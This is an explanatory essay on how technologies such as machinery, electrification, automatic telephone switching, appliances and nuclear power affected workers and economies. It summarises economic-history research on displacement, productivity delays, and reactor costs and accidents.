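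Ricardo did not conclude that governments should discourage machines. He thought that inventions usually arrived gradually and that capitalists paid for them out of new savings rather than by suddenly cutting the money they set aside for wages. He also expected cheaper goods to help capitalists save more and eventually hire more people. He argued that a country that resisted machinery would drive its capital abroad and lose the jobs altogether.

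Acemoglu and Johnson think the plight of the handloom weavers probably changed David Ricardo's mind about machinery. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined a committee on poor relief. That August, in the Peterloo Massacre, troops killed people at a Manchester reform meeting that many weavers attended. The timing is consistent with Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. They acknowledge that nobody has found when he changed his view, and his chapter on machinery does not mention weavers or power looms.

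Ricardo's example does not describe the cotton industry well. In it, workers suffer because output falls, but cotton output soared while weavers' pay collapsed. The displacement effect explains that combination better. Later economists treated Ricardo's case as an exception. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Nassau Senior allowed only two ways machinery could lower the general level of wages. One was Ricardo's, and the other was a machine that consumed more of the goods workers needed than it produced. Ricardo had made a similar point about farmers who replaced men with horses and fed the horses from land that had fed the men. Steam engines burned coal, so they did not compete with workers for food.

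### The Luddites and the riots of 1830

Workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 pamphlet proposed taxing the machines. The Luddites, who claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811. There they broke stocking frames, hand-operated knitting machines of a type more than 200 years old that the knitters themselves used. The knitters objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired untrained workers and sold shoddy stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. In Yorkshire, men who finished woollen cloth by hand attacked gig mills and shearing frames, machines that did their work. Crowds in Lancashire attacked mills that used power looms.

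In March 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking or lace frames punishable by death. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in his first speech in the House of Lords. The government sent thousands of troops to the counties where there was unrest. After trials at York in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men, though under older laws against murder, robbery and attacks on mills. Parliament soon replaced hanging for frame-breaking with transportation for life, then restored the death penalty in 1817.

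The largest wave of unrest came in the countryside. Farm labourers could earn up to half of their winter income from threshing by hand, which meant beating grain loose from the husk with a flail. A horse-driven threshing machine did the work with about a fifth of the labour. Many of these families had already lost the wife's winter income from spinning. Between 1830 and 1832, there were more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other attacks in England. They became known as the Captain Swing riots, after the name signed on threatening letters.

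Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused riots. They identified machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, such as notices of farm sales, and from agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6% of those with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

This comparison could mislead if, for instance, farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils, because early machines were profitable only for wheat and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavier soil had fewer machines and fewer riots. Before 1830 they had no less unrest than other parishes, which makes it less likely that soil affected unrest in some other way.

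By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number is implausible if taken literally, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had a newspaper advertisement for one, so each recorded machine partly stands in for several others. The study provides convincing evidence that machines contributed to the riots, but less convincing evidence of how much.

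The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, probably because labourers near a town could leave for other work. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers once kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because they could not use the soil method for them.

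A special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), an earlier draft of the 2020 article, reported that areas with riots adopted new technology and filed patents more slowly for decades afterwards. The 2020 article does not repeat this finding, so the finding is weak evidence that the rioters held back machines.

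### Factory laws and unions

Parliament did little for handloom weavers, rejecting a minimum wage for them in 1808 and again in the 1830s. It did more for factory workers, beginning with children.

The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week and created inspectors to enforce the rules. An act of 1844 extended limits on hours to women and required owners to fence off dangerous machinery. In 1847 Parliament set a ten-hour day for women and for young people under eighteen. Some owners evaded the limit by working these groups in relays, so an act of 1850 fixed the hours when they could work, in return for a slightly longer day. Men's hours fell too, because most mills could not run without women and young people.

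The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made unions illegal but were not enforced against employers. Acemoglu and Johnson report that factory owners commonly agreed not to hire workers who had left another mill in the area. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824 but restricted strikers again the next year. The skilled men who ran the spinning mules organised early and often went on strike. During a strike in the mid-1820s, employers asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a mule that would work without these men. His self-acting mule, completed in 1830, moved the carriage and wound the yarn automatically, but the men kept control of the job by supervising the younger workers who joined broken threads.

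Unions later negotiated lists of standard piece rates. A list agreed in Blackburn in 1853 set common rates for power-loom weaving across the town's mills. In Lancashire weaving, such lists generally applied to women as well as men. In the 1870s, spinners in Oldham won a list that shared the gain from faster machinery between them and their employers.

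## Electricity

Electricity extended human capability in some kinds of work and replaced people in others. It created the job of telephone operator, which employed about 4% of young, white, American-born working women by 1920, and then took over much of that job within twenty years. In factories, the electric motor first replaced another machine, the steam engine, so the change was less clear-cut.

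### From one engine to many motors

A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine. The engine turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines. More belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of driving machines from shafts. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Every shaft turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and friction in the shafting took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

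American manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Many early users just replaced the engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and pulleys. The mill could now take its power from a dam upriver, but it kept the shafts, which lost power to friction, and left the machines in rows. Energy usually made up only 0.5–3% of a product's cost, so even halving the energy bill would have cut costs by at most 1.5%.

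In the 1890s some owners divided the shafting. At General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned separate shafts for different groups of machines, so one department could work late without turning the shafts in all the others. Dividing the shafting typically cut coal use by 20–25%. A few owners gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

With unit drive, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, which reduced the time spent moving materials. The space under the ceiling was free for travelling cranes and better lighting. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up heavy shafts, and belts no longer threw greasy dust around the room. Workers could change a machine's speed without stopping to shift a belt. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in its existing building.

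In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and owners with disappointing results had less reason to report them, so the typical gain was probably smaller. But the reports explain why manufacturers came to care much more about raising output than about saving coal.

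### The delay before productivity rose

Unit drive spread slowly. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as when machines shared a motor. The largest gains required a new layout and often a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. Many small firms could not afford a generator and had to wait for a utility to sell them power.

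Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with productivity set to 100 in 1899, show how long this took:

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Electricity's share of factory power more than doubled between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour grew by only 12% in that decade, compared with 72% in the next. Devine attributes much of the later growth to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. He thinks unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. Nobody collected statistics on how factories distributed their power, so he infers the date from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities.

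The economic historian Paul David made the delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity. He counted about four decades between Edison's first power stations and the productivity surge of the 1920s. He estimated that growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth between the 1910s and the 1920s. David thought owners had good reasons to wait, because their old factories were still usable, electricity was expensive at first, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design for it.

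Growth theory does not require a major technology to take decades to raise productivity, though many readers drew that general rule from the case of electricity. Bekar and colleagues point out that only the first models built after Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's article made a slowdown inevitable, and that economists had designed those models to produce one.

The evidence from electricity itself is also less clear than David's account suggests. *Powering Up productivity* uses data on industries within American counties from 1890 to 1940. It compares industries that used a lot of energy before electrification with those that used little, in places nearer to and farther from early hydroelectric plants. Electricity raised output per worker quickly, and the gains lasted. Firms also invested more in capital and reorganised work soon after electrifying.

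These findings can both be right. If each factory became more productive soon after it electrified, but most factories electrified late, national productivity would still have risen late. In that case, the delay came mainly from the slow spread of electricity, and much less from the time owners needed to learn to use it. A technology that needed no new power lines or buildings could spread faster.

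Many more industries also adopted moving assembly lines in the 1920s, and these were easier to lay out once machines had their own motors. This makes it hard to say how much of the surge came from electricity alone.

### Which factory tasks gained and lost

Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturing output rose by 64%, while hours worked in manufacturing fell by 5%. Cheaper production therefore did not increase the total amount of factory work. *Powering Up productivity* likewise found that in some markets output per worker grew but employment did not.

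The effect also differed between tasks. In *Taking technology to task*, Gray (2013) used a 1949 government dictionary to record what workers did in more than 4,000 occupations, then studied how demand for these tasks changed as American factories electrified between 1880 and 1940. Electrification raised demand for clerical work, calculation, planning and dealing with people, relative to manual work. It reduced relative demand for jobs that required dexterity, which were mostly in the middle of the skill range. Workers at the top and bottom therefore gained at the expense of those in the middle, a pattern Gray calls "hollowing out" and compares with the effects of computers.

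These estimates come from simple regressions, so they may partly reflect other differences between factories that electrified early and late. They still complicate Frey's description of the electrified factory as an enabling technology, because it may have enabled clerks and planners while reducing the need for skilled manual workers.

The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz gave a more favourable account in 1998, finding that industries which relied more on purchased electricity tended to employ better-educated production workers and pay them more. Motors and cranes had taken over much of the hauling and lifting, while the new machinery required workers who could maintain it and read instructions. Both results can hold, because an industry can hire workers with more schooling while needing less dexterity. But Goldin and Katz's account implies that unskilled labourers lost most, whereas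 in Gray's they did better than workers with mid-level skills.

### Telephone operators

Mechanical telephone switching was a much clearer substitution. Before it, each subscriber's line ran to a local exchange, where an operator asked the caller for a number and plugged a wire into the right socket. This became harder as the network grew. The hundredth subscriber added 99 possible connections, the ten-thousandth added 9,999, and calls in large cities often had to pass through more than one operator.

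The telephone operator's job was demanding but desirable, since it paid better than alternatives such as factory work. Companies looked for young women with a high-school education, a pleasant voice and quick hands. AT&T, which dominated the industry, did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

With mechanical switching, callers took over the small task of entering the number on a rotary dial. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit.

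Inventors developed a working automatic telephone switching system in the early 1890s, but AT&T began to adopt the technology only in 1919 and did not finish until 1978. The economists Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that call switching affected nearly every other part of AT&T's business, so the company had to adapt its operations and the machines to each other. Converting a city meant distributing new telephones, assigning new numbers and printing new directories. Automatic switching was also profitable only in larger markets until the technology improved.

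Once everything was ready, the changeover took a few minutes, but similar towns could make it years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences to measure what happened to the women who had done the work and those who would otherwise have done it.

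They collected changeover dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then compared 261 American cities that changed over by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. They left out cities with more than 100,000 people in 1920 because those usually changed over one district at a time. Larger cities tended to automate first, so the comparison allows for different trends in cities of different sizes. The number of young operators fell by 50–80% immediately after a changeover.

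**Women who were already operators**
Historians often lose track of women between censuses because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross avoided this problem by using FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' family trees. They followed about 27,000 operators for ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

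At the end of the decade, operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to still be telephone-company operators. Because many would have left anyway, this cut their chance of staying in the job by about a third. Women over 25 were hurt most, and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those no longer working made up more than half of the older operators who lost their jobs. Operators of any age who still had paid work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

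A government survey published in 1933 covers the first year. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs elsewhere, some of them in shops and offices. Many had spent time unemployed, and many earned less than before.

Women aged 16 to 25 who came later, and would otherwise have become operators, did better. After a changeover, the share of women in this age group working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job hardly changed. The best estimate is that other work made up for nearly all of the lost operator jobs, though the margin of error is wide enough that the study cannot quite rule out, by the usual statistical standards, an equally large fall in employment.

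Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points, as typists and secretaries by 0.5, and as beauticians by 0.1. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less. On average, young women with jobs worked in occupations that paid about 1% less than the occupations they would otherwise have had.

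Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young women once the exchanges stopped hiring so many, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory that new tasks can offset displacement. Cheaper telephone calls do not explain the new jobs, because dialling raised productivity very little. New kinds of work were fairly common at the time. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use Autor and colleagues' data to estimate that job titles added during the 1930s accounted for 9.7% of American employment in 1940. But young women's employment recovered less in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression, when employers had less reason to hire them for other work.

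National totals don't show most of this. The telephone industry had 135,000 operators in 1920, a peak of 182,000 around 1930, and 153,000 in 1940. The number remained high because the network was growing and long-distance calls still needed operators. Between 1920 and 1940, the share of operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69% to 28%. The remaining work was more complex and went to older, more experienced women, while the technicians who maintained the switches were mostly men.

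### Appliances and housework

Household appliances also took over tasks that women did, but housewives did not lose wages when a machine did the washing. They could use the time saved to do less housework or to get more done.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that American women mostly used new household technology to get more done. Before electricity and piped water, men chopped wood, children carried water, and many families who could afford it hired a laundress or sent their washing out. The technology removed much of the work that other people did, and the housewife did the remaining tasks alone and more often. A family that had beaten its carpets outside a few times a year now expected her to vacuum every week. People changed their clothes more often, and washing machines brought laundry back into the home.

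Surveys of how people spent their time support Cowan. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s.

Economists have been more inclined to credit appliances with freeing women for paid work. In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu described a 1940s test in which a farm wife did a 38-pound load of laundry both by hand and with electric appliances. The appliances cut washing from four hours to 41 minutes and ironing from four and a half hours to one and three-quarters. The economists built such savings into a model of family decisions and found that appliances could explain more than half of the twentieth-century rise in married women's employment.

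That result shows what appliances could have done, and it depends on the model's assumptions about how families use the time they save. In a 2010 study, Daniele Coen-Pirani, Alexis León and Steven Lugauer used census records from 1960 and 1970 instead. Women with jobs can more easily afford a washing machine, so comparing owners with non-owners would mislead. They therefore used appliance ownership among single women in each state to predict ownership among married women. They found that appliances contributed to the rise in married women's employment during the 1960s.

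Vanek's figures do not rule this out, because they cover only women who stayed at home. If appliances helped some women take jobs, her figures left those women out. The economist Valerie Ramey avoided this problem in 2009 by estimating housework for all women of working age. She found that it fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another twelve by 2005. Cowan was therefore right that appliances did little to shorten a full-time housewife's week. But much of the fall in housework among all women came after most American homes had a refrigerator and a washing machine, so higher pay for women, smaller families and changing attitudes probably mattered too.

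### Power lines to the farms

In the early 1930s nearly nine in ten American city homes had electricity, but only about one farm in ten did. Most farm women still carried water and washed clothes by hand.

Private utilities left farms out because too few customers would share the cost of each line. If a mile of power line cost $1,500, fifty houses on a city street would each cover $30, while three farms would each cover $500. Companies often asked farmers to pay for the line in advance and then charged them high rates. Farmers who did connect used little electricity beyond lighting, which seemed to confirm that they were poor customers.

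Even supporters were unsure how farmers would use electricity. A University of Houston essay describes a 1926 book that called for electrifying agriculture. The book's author mentioned grindstones, milking machines and the farmhouse, but had no clear idea how much else farmers would do with the power.

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935, and Congress gave it a firmer legal basis the next year. The agency first hoped to work through existing utilities, but they had little interest in serving most of the farms without power, so it lent mainly to cooperatives that farmers formed and owned. Members typically paid $5 to join, and the cooperative repaid the government over about 25 years at low interest. The agency also financed house wiring and appliances, because a cooperative needed its members to use enough electricity to cover its costs.

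Its engineers designed a lighter standard line with fewer poles, and crews built long stretches at a time, each repeating a single job. The cost fell below $1,000 a mile. Some private companies responded by running "spite lines" to the most profitable farms in an area so that a cooperative could not afford to serve the others.

About a third of American farms had electricity by 1940 and more than nine in ten by the mid-1950s. The agency was only partly responsible for this growth, since private utilities also extended their lines and farm incomes recovered during the war. Economists have tried to isolate the effects by comparing counties that got loans or power at different times.

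In *Flip the Switch* (2015), Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback found that the Rural Electrification Administration's loans between 1935 and 1940 raised crop output and productivity and helped keep land values from falling, but had much smaller effects outside farming. Borrowers eventually repaid nearly all the money, so the programme cost taxpayers fairly little.

In a 2020 article, Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini studied the spread of the power grid from 1930 to 1960. Rural counties that gained electricity had more farm workers, larger farm populations and higher property values than they would have had without it. The benefits exceeded the costs even in sparsely populated areas, and counties that got power early grew faster for decades afterwards.

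The utilities may have been right that many farm lines would lose money at existing rates and construction costs. But they assumed that construction costs would stay high, and they didn't count what electricity was worth to farmers beyond their monthly bills. Milking machines and electric pumps reduced the labour needed for some farm tasks, yet the newly connected counties kept more people in farming, probably because electricity made farms more productive and rural homes more comfortable.

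## Nuclear power

When the first commercial nuclear reactors opened in the 1950s, they produced the same electricity that coal, oil and falling water already supplied. Nuclear power therefore substituted for coal and oil more than for people, so it fits the distinction between extending and substituting for human capability less well than any of the other cases. Its status as a general-purpose technology is also the most doubtful.

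### Heat from a chain reaction

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two smaller nuclei and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei. In a bomb, the number of splits grows explosively. Reactor operators hold the reaction steady, mainly with control rods that absorb surplus neutrons, so that each split causes, on average, exactly one more. In most reactors, water around the fuel carries away the heat and slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. The heat makes steam, which turns a turbine as in a coal plant. According to Ruttan, electric utilities assumed a reactor was "just another way to boil water", so they did little nuclear research.

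A large coal plant burns about three million tonnes of coal a year. A reactor with the same output needs about 25 tonnes of new fuel, which takes far fewer people to mine and transport. But American coal mines had already lost most of their jobs for other reasons. They employed more than 860,000 people in 1923 and about 140,000 in 1970, when nuclear plants still supplied less than 2% of the country's electricity. Nuclear power created some new tasks, such as operating reactors and monitoring radiation, which require expertise that few people have.

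### The disputed classification

Bekar and colleagues tested whether electricity has close substitutes by imagining that it disappeared. If nuclear power disappeared, utilities would burn more coal and gas or build more dams, wind farms and solar panels. Navies would lose submarines that can stay underwater for months, and hospitals would find some radioactive tracers harder to get, but these are narrow uses. Nuclear power has close substitutes in its main use, generating electricity, so it does not meet this criterion, one of the six.

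Engineers tried to find wider uses for nuclear power. The United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. It also built a nuclear cargo ship, the *Savannah*, which cost too much to run, and tested nuclear explosions as a way to dig harbours and canals. Even a small reactor needs heavy shielding, which ruled out most vehicles. Like the hydrogen fuel cell, nuclear power could have been a general-purpose technology but did not become cheap or convenient enough to spread.

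Ruttan nevertheless counted nuclear power as a general-purpose technology. In a 2006 lecture, he said that all six technologies on his list had affected products and productivity across many industries, and that military research and purchasing had helped to develop each of them. He called nuclear power the "most clear-cut example" of a technology that nobody would have developed without military spending. The economist Jurgen Brauer disagreed when he reviewed Ruttan in 2007. He also asked in what sense nuclear power was general-purpose, since it supplied 20% of American electricity and only 8% of the energy the country used.

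Brauer's second objection is convincing. A military origin helps to explain why a technology exists, but not how widely it spread. Ruttan himself conceded in the lecture that nuclear power seemed unlikely to make the electricity industry a leading source of growth again. His evidence for the military origin is stronger. In 1942 officials expected the atomic bomb to cost about $100 million. By the first test in July 1945, the Manhattan Project had spent about $2 billion, and its factories and laboratories were roughly as large as the American car industry. The factories included plants that enriched uranium by raising its proportion of uranium-235. Ruttan reports that without those plants, commercial reactors would not have been economic until at least the mid-1970s.

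### "Too cheap to meter"

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that nuclear energy could benefit all mankind. His "Atoms for Peace" speech promised abundant electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world", as quoted in UBC's *Nuclear Is Not the Solution* (2024). According to RAND's *Perspective on Nuclear Energy*, many people also hoped that civilian nuclear energy would displace the military kind and close the gap between rich and poor countries.

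The next year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians still argue about whether he meant ordinary reactors or nuclear fusion, which remained experimental. For ordinary reactors, the forecast was unrealistic even with free fuel, because customers would still have had to pay for the plant and the power lines. By the 1960s the commission estimated that reactors would cost much more to build than coal plants, but it expected cheap fuel to make up the difference.

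The Navy did much to determine which reactor American power plants would use. In 1950 it chose a water-cooled design for its first nuclear submarine. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, ran the submarine programme and also headed its reactor work at the Atomic Energy Commission. When Eisenhower wanted a civilian programme, this design was the most readily available. The first commercial-scale American plant, which began operating at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used a version of it. Engineers at an international conference in 1955 discussed about a hundred types of reactor, but by the mid-1960s American industry had settled on two, both cooled by ordinary water.

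The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that the early lead of water-cooled reactors became self-reinforcing, because companies gained experience with them and had less reason to develop other designs. Some engineers thought gas-cooled reactors would have been better in the long run. Nobody can be sure, because no other design got the same investment.

### France, the United States and Germany

| | Main decision-makers | Peak share of electricity | Share in 2024 |
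|---|---|---|---|
| France | National government and the state utility | Nearly 80% | About two-thirds |
| United States | Private utilities, regulators, courts and state governments | About 20% | Just under 20% |
| Germany | Parliament, under pressure from a protest movement | About 30% | None |

France got much of its electricity from imported oil when oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a large programme of reactors without a vote in parliament. The state utility, Électricité de France, ordered long series of nearly identical reactors from one manufacturer. By 1990 reactors supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity.

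In the United States, dozens of utilities ordered reactors of many designs. They later cancelled every plant ordered after 1974, according to Ruttan, and ordered no more for decades after 1978. The decline therefore began before March 1979, when a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, while interest rates and construction costs were rising.

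The accident added to the problems of plants still under construction. Regulators required new equipment and evacuation plans, and the plans gave local governments a way to object. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused to take part in an evacuation plan for the Shoreham plant, saying that no evacuation could work there. The utility had spent about $6 billion on the reactor, which was finished but never ran commercially, and agreed in 1989 to hand it to New York State for a dollar. Americans kept using the reactors they already had, however, and better operation raised their output by about 40% between 1990 and 2000.

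West Germany also built reactors in the 1970s, but it had a strong protest movement, which helped to create the Green Party. A 2002 law limited how long German reactors could run. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended those limits in 2010, then reversed the decision in 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. It closed eight of Germany's 17 reactors almost at once. The last three shut on 15 April 2023, a few months later than planned because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

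The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate the cost of Germany's reactor closures after Fukushima. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from fossil fuels killed more people. Germany was also expanding wind and solar power quickly, but it could have used that growth to close more coal plants. The estimate is good evidence that closing working reactors early was expensive, but it doesn't establish how much people should be willing to pay to avoid a small chance of a very large accident.

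AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites nuclear power as a case of countries giving up large benefits because they feared a technology's dangers. That describes Germany better than the United States, where many utilities stopped ordering reactors because they no longer expected to make money from them.

### Did reactors have to become more expensive?

In 2010 Arnulf Grubler, who studies energy systems, estimated that the cost per kilowatt of French nuclear capacity had more than tripled in real terms between the first reactors and the last. Yet France had nearly everything that should have made reactors cheaper with practice: one buyer, one main builder, standard designs and stable rules. Grubler called the rise in cost "negative learning by doing" and thought that large, complex plants, each needing changes for its site, might be inherently hard to make cheaper.

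Grubler had to infer the cost of each plant from the utility's yearly spending. In 2012 France's national audit office published figures from the utility, which showed a much smaller rise. In 2010 prices, the first plant in the series cost about €1,070 per kilowatt. The most expensive, at Chooz, cost about €2,060, but the last, at Civaux, cost about €1,370.

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much more slowly in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. The researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

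In a 2017 reply, Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler objected that these were "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion, spread evenly over the construction period, and the interest rate is 8%. When the plant opens, the owner owes about $6.1 billion if construction took five years, and about $8.2 billion if it took twelve, the average Ruttan gives for later American plants. Overnight costs understate how much delays add to the total, but they are still useful for comparing what builders spent on labour and materials. The critics also questioned the South Korean figures, which came from the industry and were hard for outsiders to check.

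In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the construction costs of American nuclear plants to see what had become more expensive. They found that later plants of the same design usually cost more than the first. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. Safety rules explained only part of the rise. At recent plants, workers' hourly output was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected, often because they were waiting for materials, instructions or inspections.

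Safety rules could also raise costs indirectly, for instance when a rule change forced builders to redo finished work. Ruttan gives this more weight and doubts that the frequent changes made plants much safer. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, partly blamed public debate. He said that unlikely accidents came to seem plausible once people discussed them, so engineers added "safety system after safety system". The Scientist's *Scientists and Education* notes that he still praised America's habit of debating such questions openly.

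These studies suggest that costs did not have to rise as far as they did in the United States. But only South Korea seems to have cut them over a long period, by building similar plants steadily with experienced crews. Countries that stop building for decades lose that experience. *The Next Nuclear Renaissance?* (Thomas, 2025) describes the designs, including the AP1000 and the EPR, that companies promoted in the 2000s under the label "Gen III+", which nobody clearly defined. Two AP1000 reactors at Vogtle in Georgia opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion instead of about $14 billion. France's first EPR, at Flamanville, joined the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its original budget.

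### Reactors for data centres

Reactors supplied about 9% of the world's electricity in 2024, down from a peak of about 17.5% in 1996, according to the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an annual survey often critical of the industry. They generated about as much electricity as in the mid-2000s, but total production had grown substantially.

Technology companies have recently promised to buy more nuclear power, because data centres need electricity day and night. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had run until 2019, if its owner restarted it. In October 2025 Google made a similar agreement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which closed in 2020 and which its owner hopes to reopen in 2029. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements covering up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, some from existing plants and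 some from new reactors.

Restarting a closed plant avoids most of the construction that made reactors so expensive, but few are in good enough condition. New reactors also face cheaper competition than they did in the 1970s. According to a 2025 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, energy models in the 1990s and early 2000s gave nuclear power a clear role in cutting emissions, until solar and wind became so cheap that they outcompeted it. Crooked Timber's *Paper reactors and paper tigers* (2025) predicts that new reactors will remain a sideshow even if companies build them.

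The Breakthrough Institute's *Uninformed Nuclear Pessimism* replies that the same reasoning would have written off solar power decades ago, when it was also far from competitive. The institute does not expect reactors to produce most electricity, but considers them worth having even at high cost because they run in any weather. The comparison with solar is only partly reassuring, because factories make solar panels by the million, which gives manufacturers many chances to improve them, while a country may build only a few large reactors in a decade. Some companies hope to solve this problem by making small reactors in factories, but they have not yet shown that doing so is cheaper.

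### Perrow on Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Control rods dropped and ended the chain reaction within seconds. But fuel keeps giving off heat after the reaction stops, at first about 6% of full power, because the radioactive fragments of split nuclei continue to decay.

A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They also inferred from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

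The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small failures in nuclear plants would sooner or later combine into a serious accident, even with better operators, because the plants are both complex and tightly coupled. In his terms, they are complex because their parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. They are tightly coupled because one failure quickly causes another, with little time to step in. A university has only the first property, since mistakes there rarely spread fast, and a dam has only the second, since its parts affect each other in simple ways. Perrow called these serious accidents "normal" because they came from the nature of the system, even if they were rare.

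Perrow argued that extra safety devices help only up to a point, because they add parts that can interact. He also thought the demands of running a nuclear plant conflict, since tight coupling requires strict central control, so that everyone reacts at once in the prescribed way, while complexity requires people on the spot who can work out what is happening and improvise. He concluded that no organisation could do both well enough, and that countries should abandon nuclear power.

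In 2001 another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, argued that Three Mile Island was a poor example of Perrow's theory. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors had warned that this could be dangerous, but the company did not pass the warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island. The accident was therefore more foreseeable than Perrow suggested, and ordinary good management might have prevented it. This weakens his claim that such accidents are inevitable, though it does not remove the conflict between strict procedures and improvisation.

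### Weinberg's "Faustian bargain"

Weinberg wanted to keep nuclear power, but in a 1971 lecture, published in *Science* the next year, he said that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain". They offered society an almost inexhaustible source of energy, and in return society had to supply "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that it was not used to. Nuclear Green (2010), a blog that favours nuclear power, quotes the passage.

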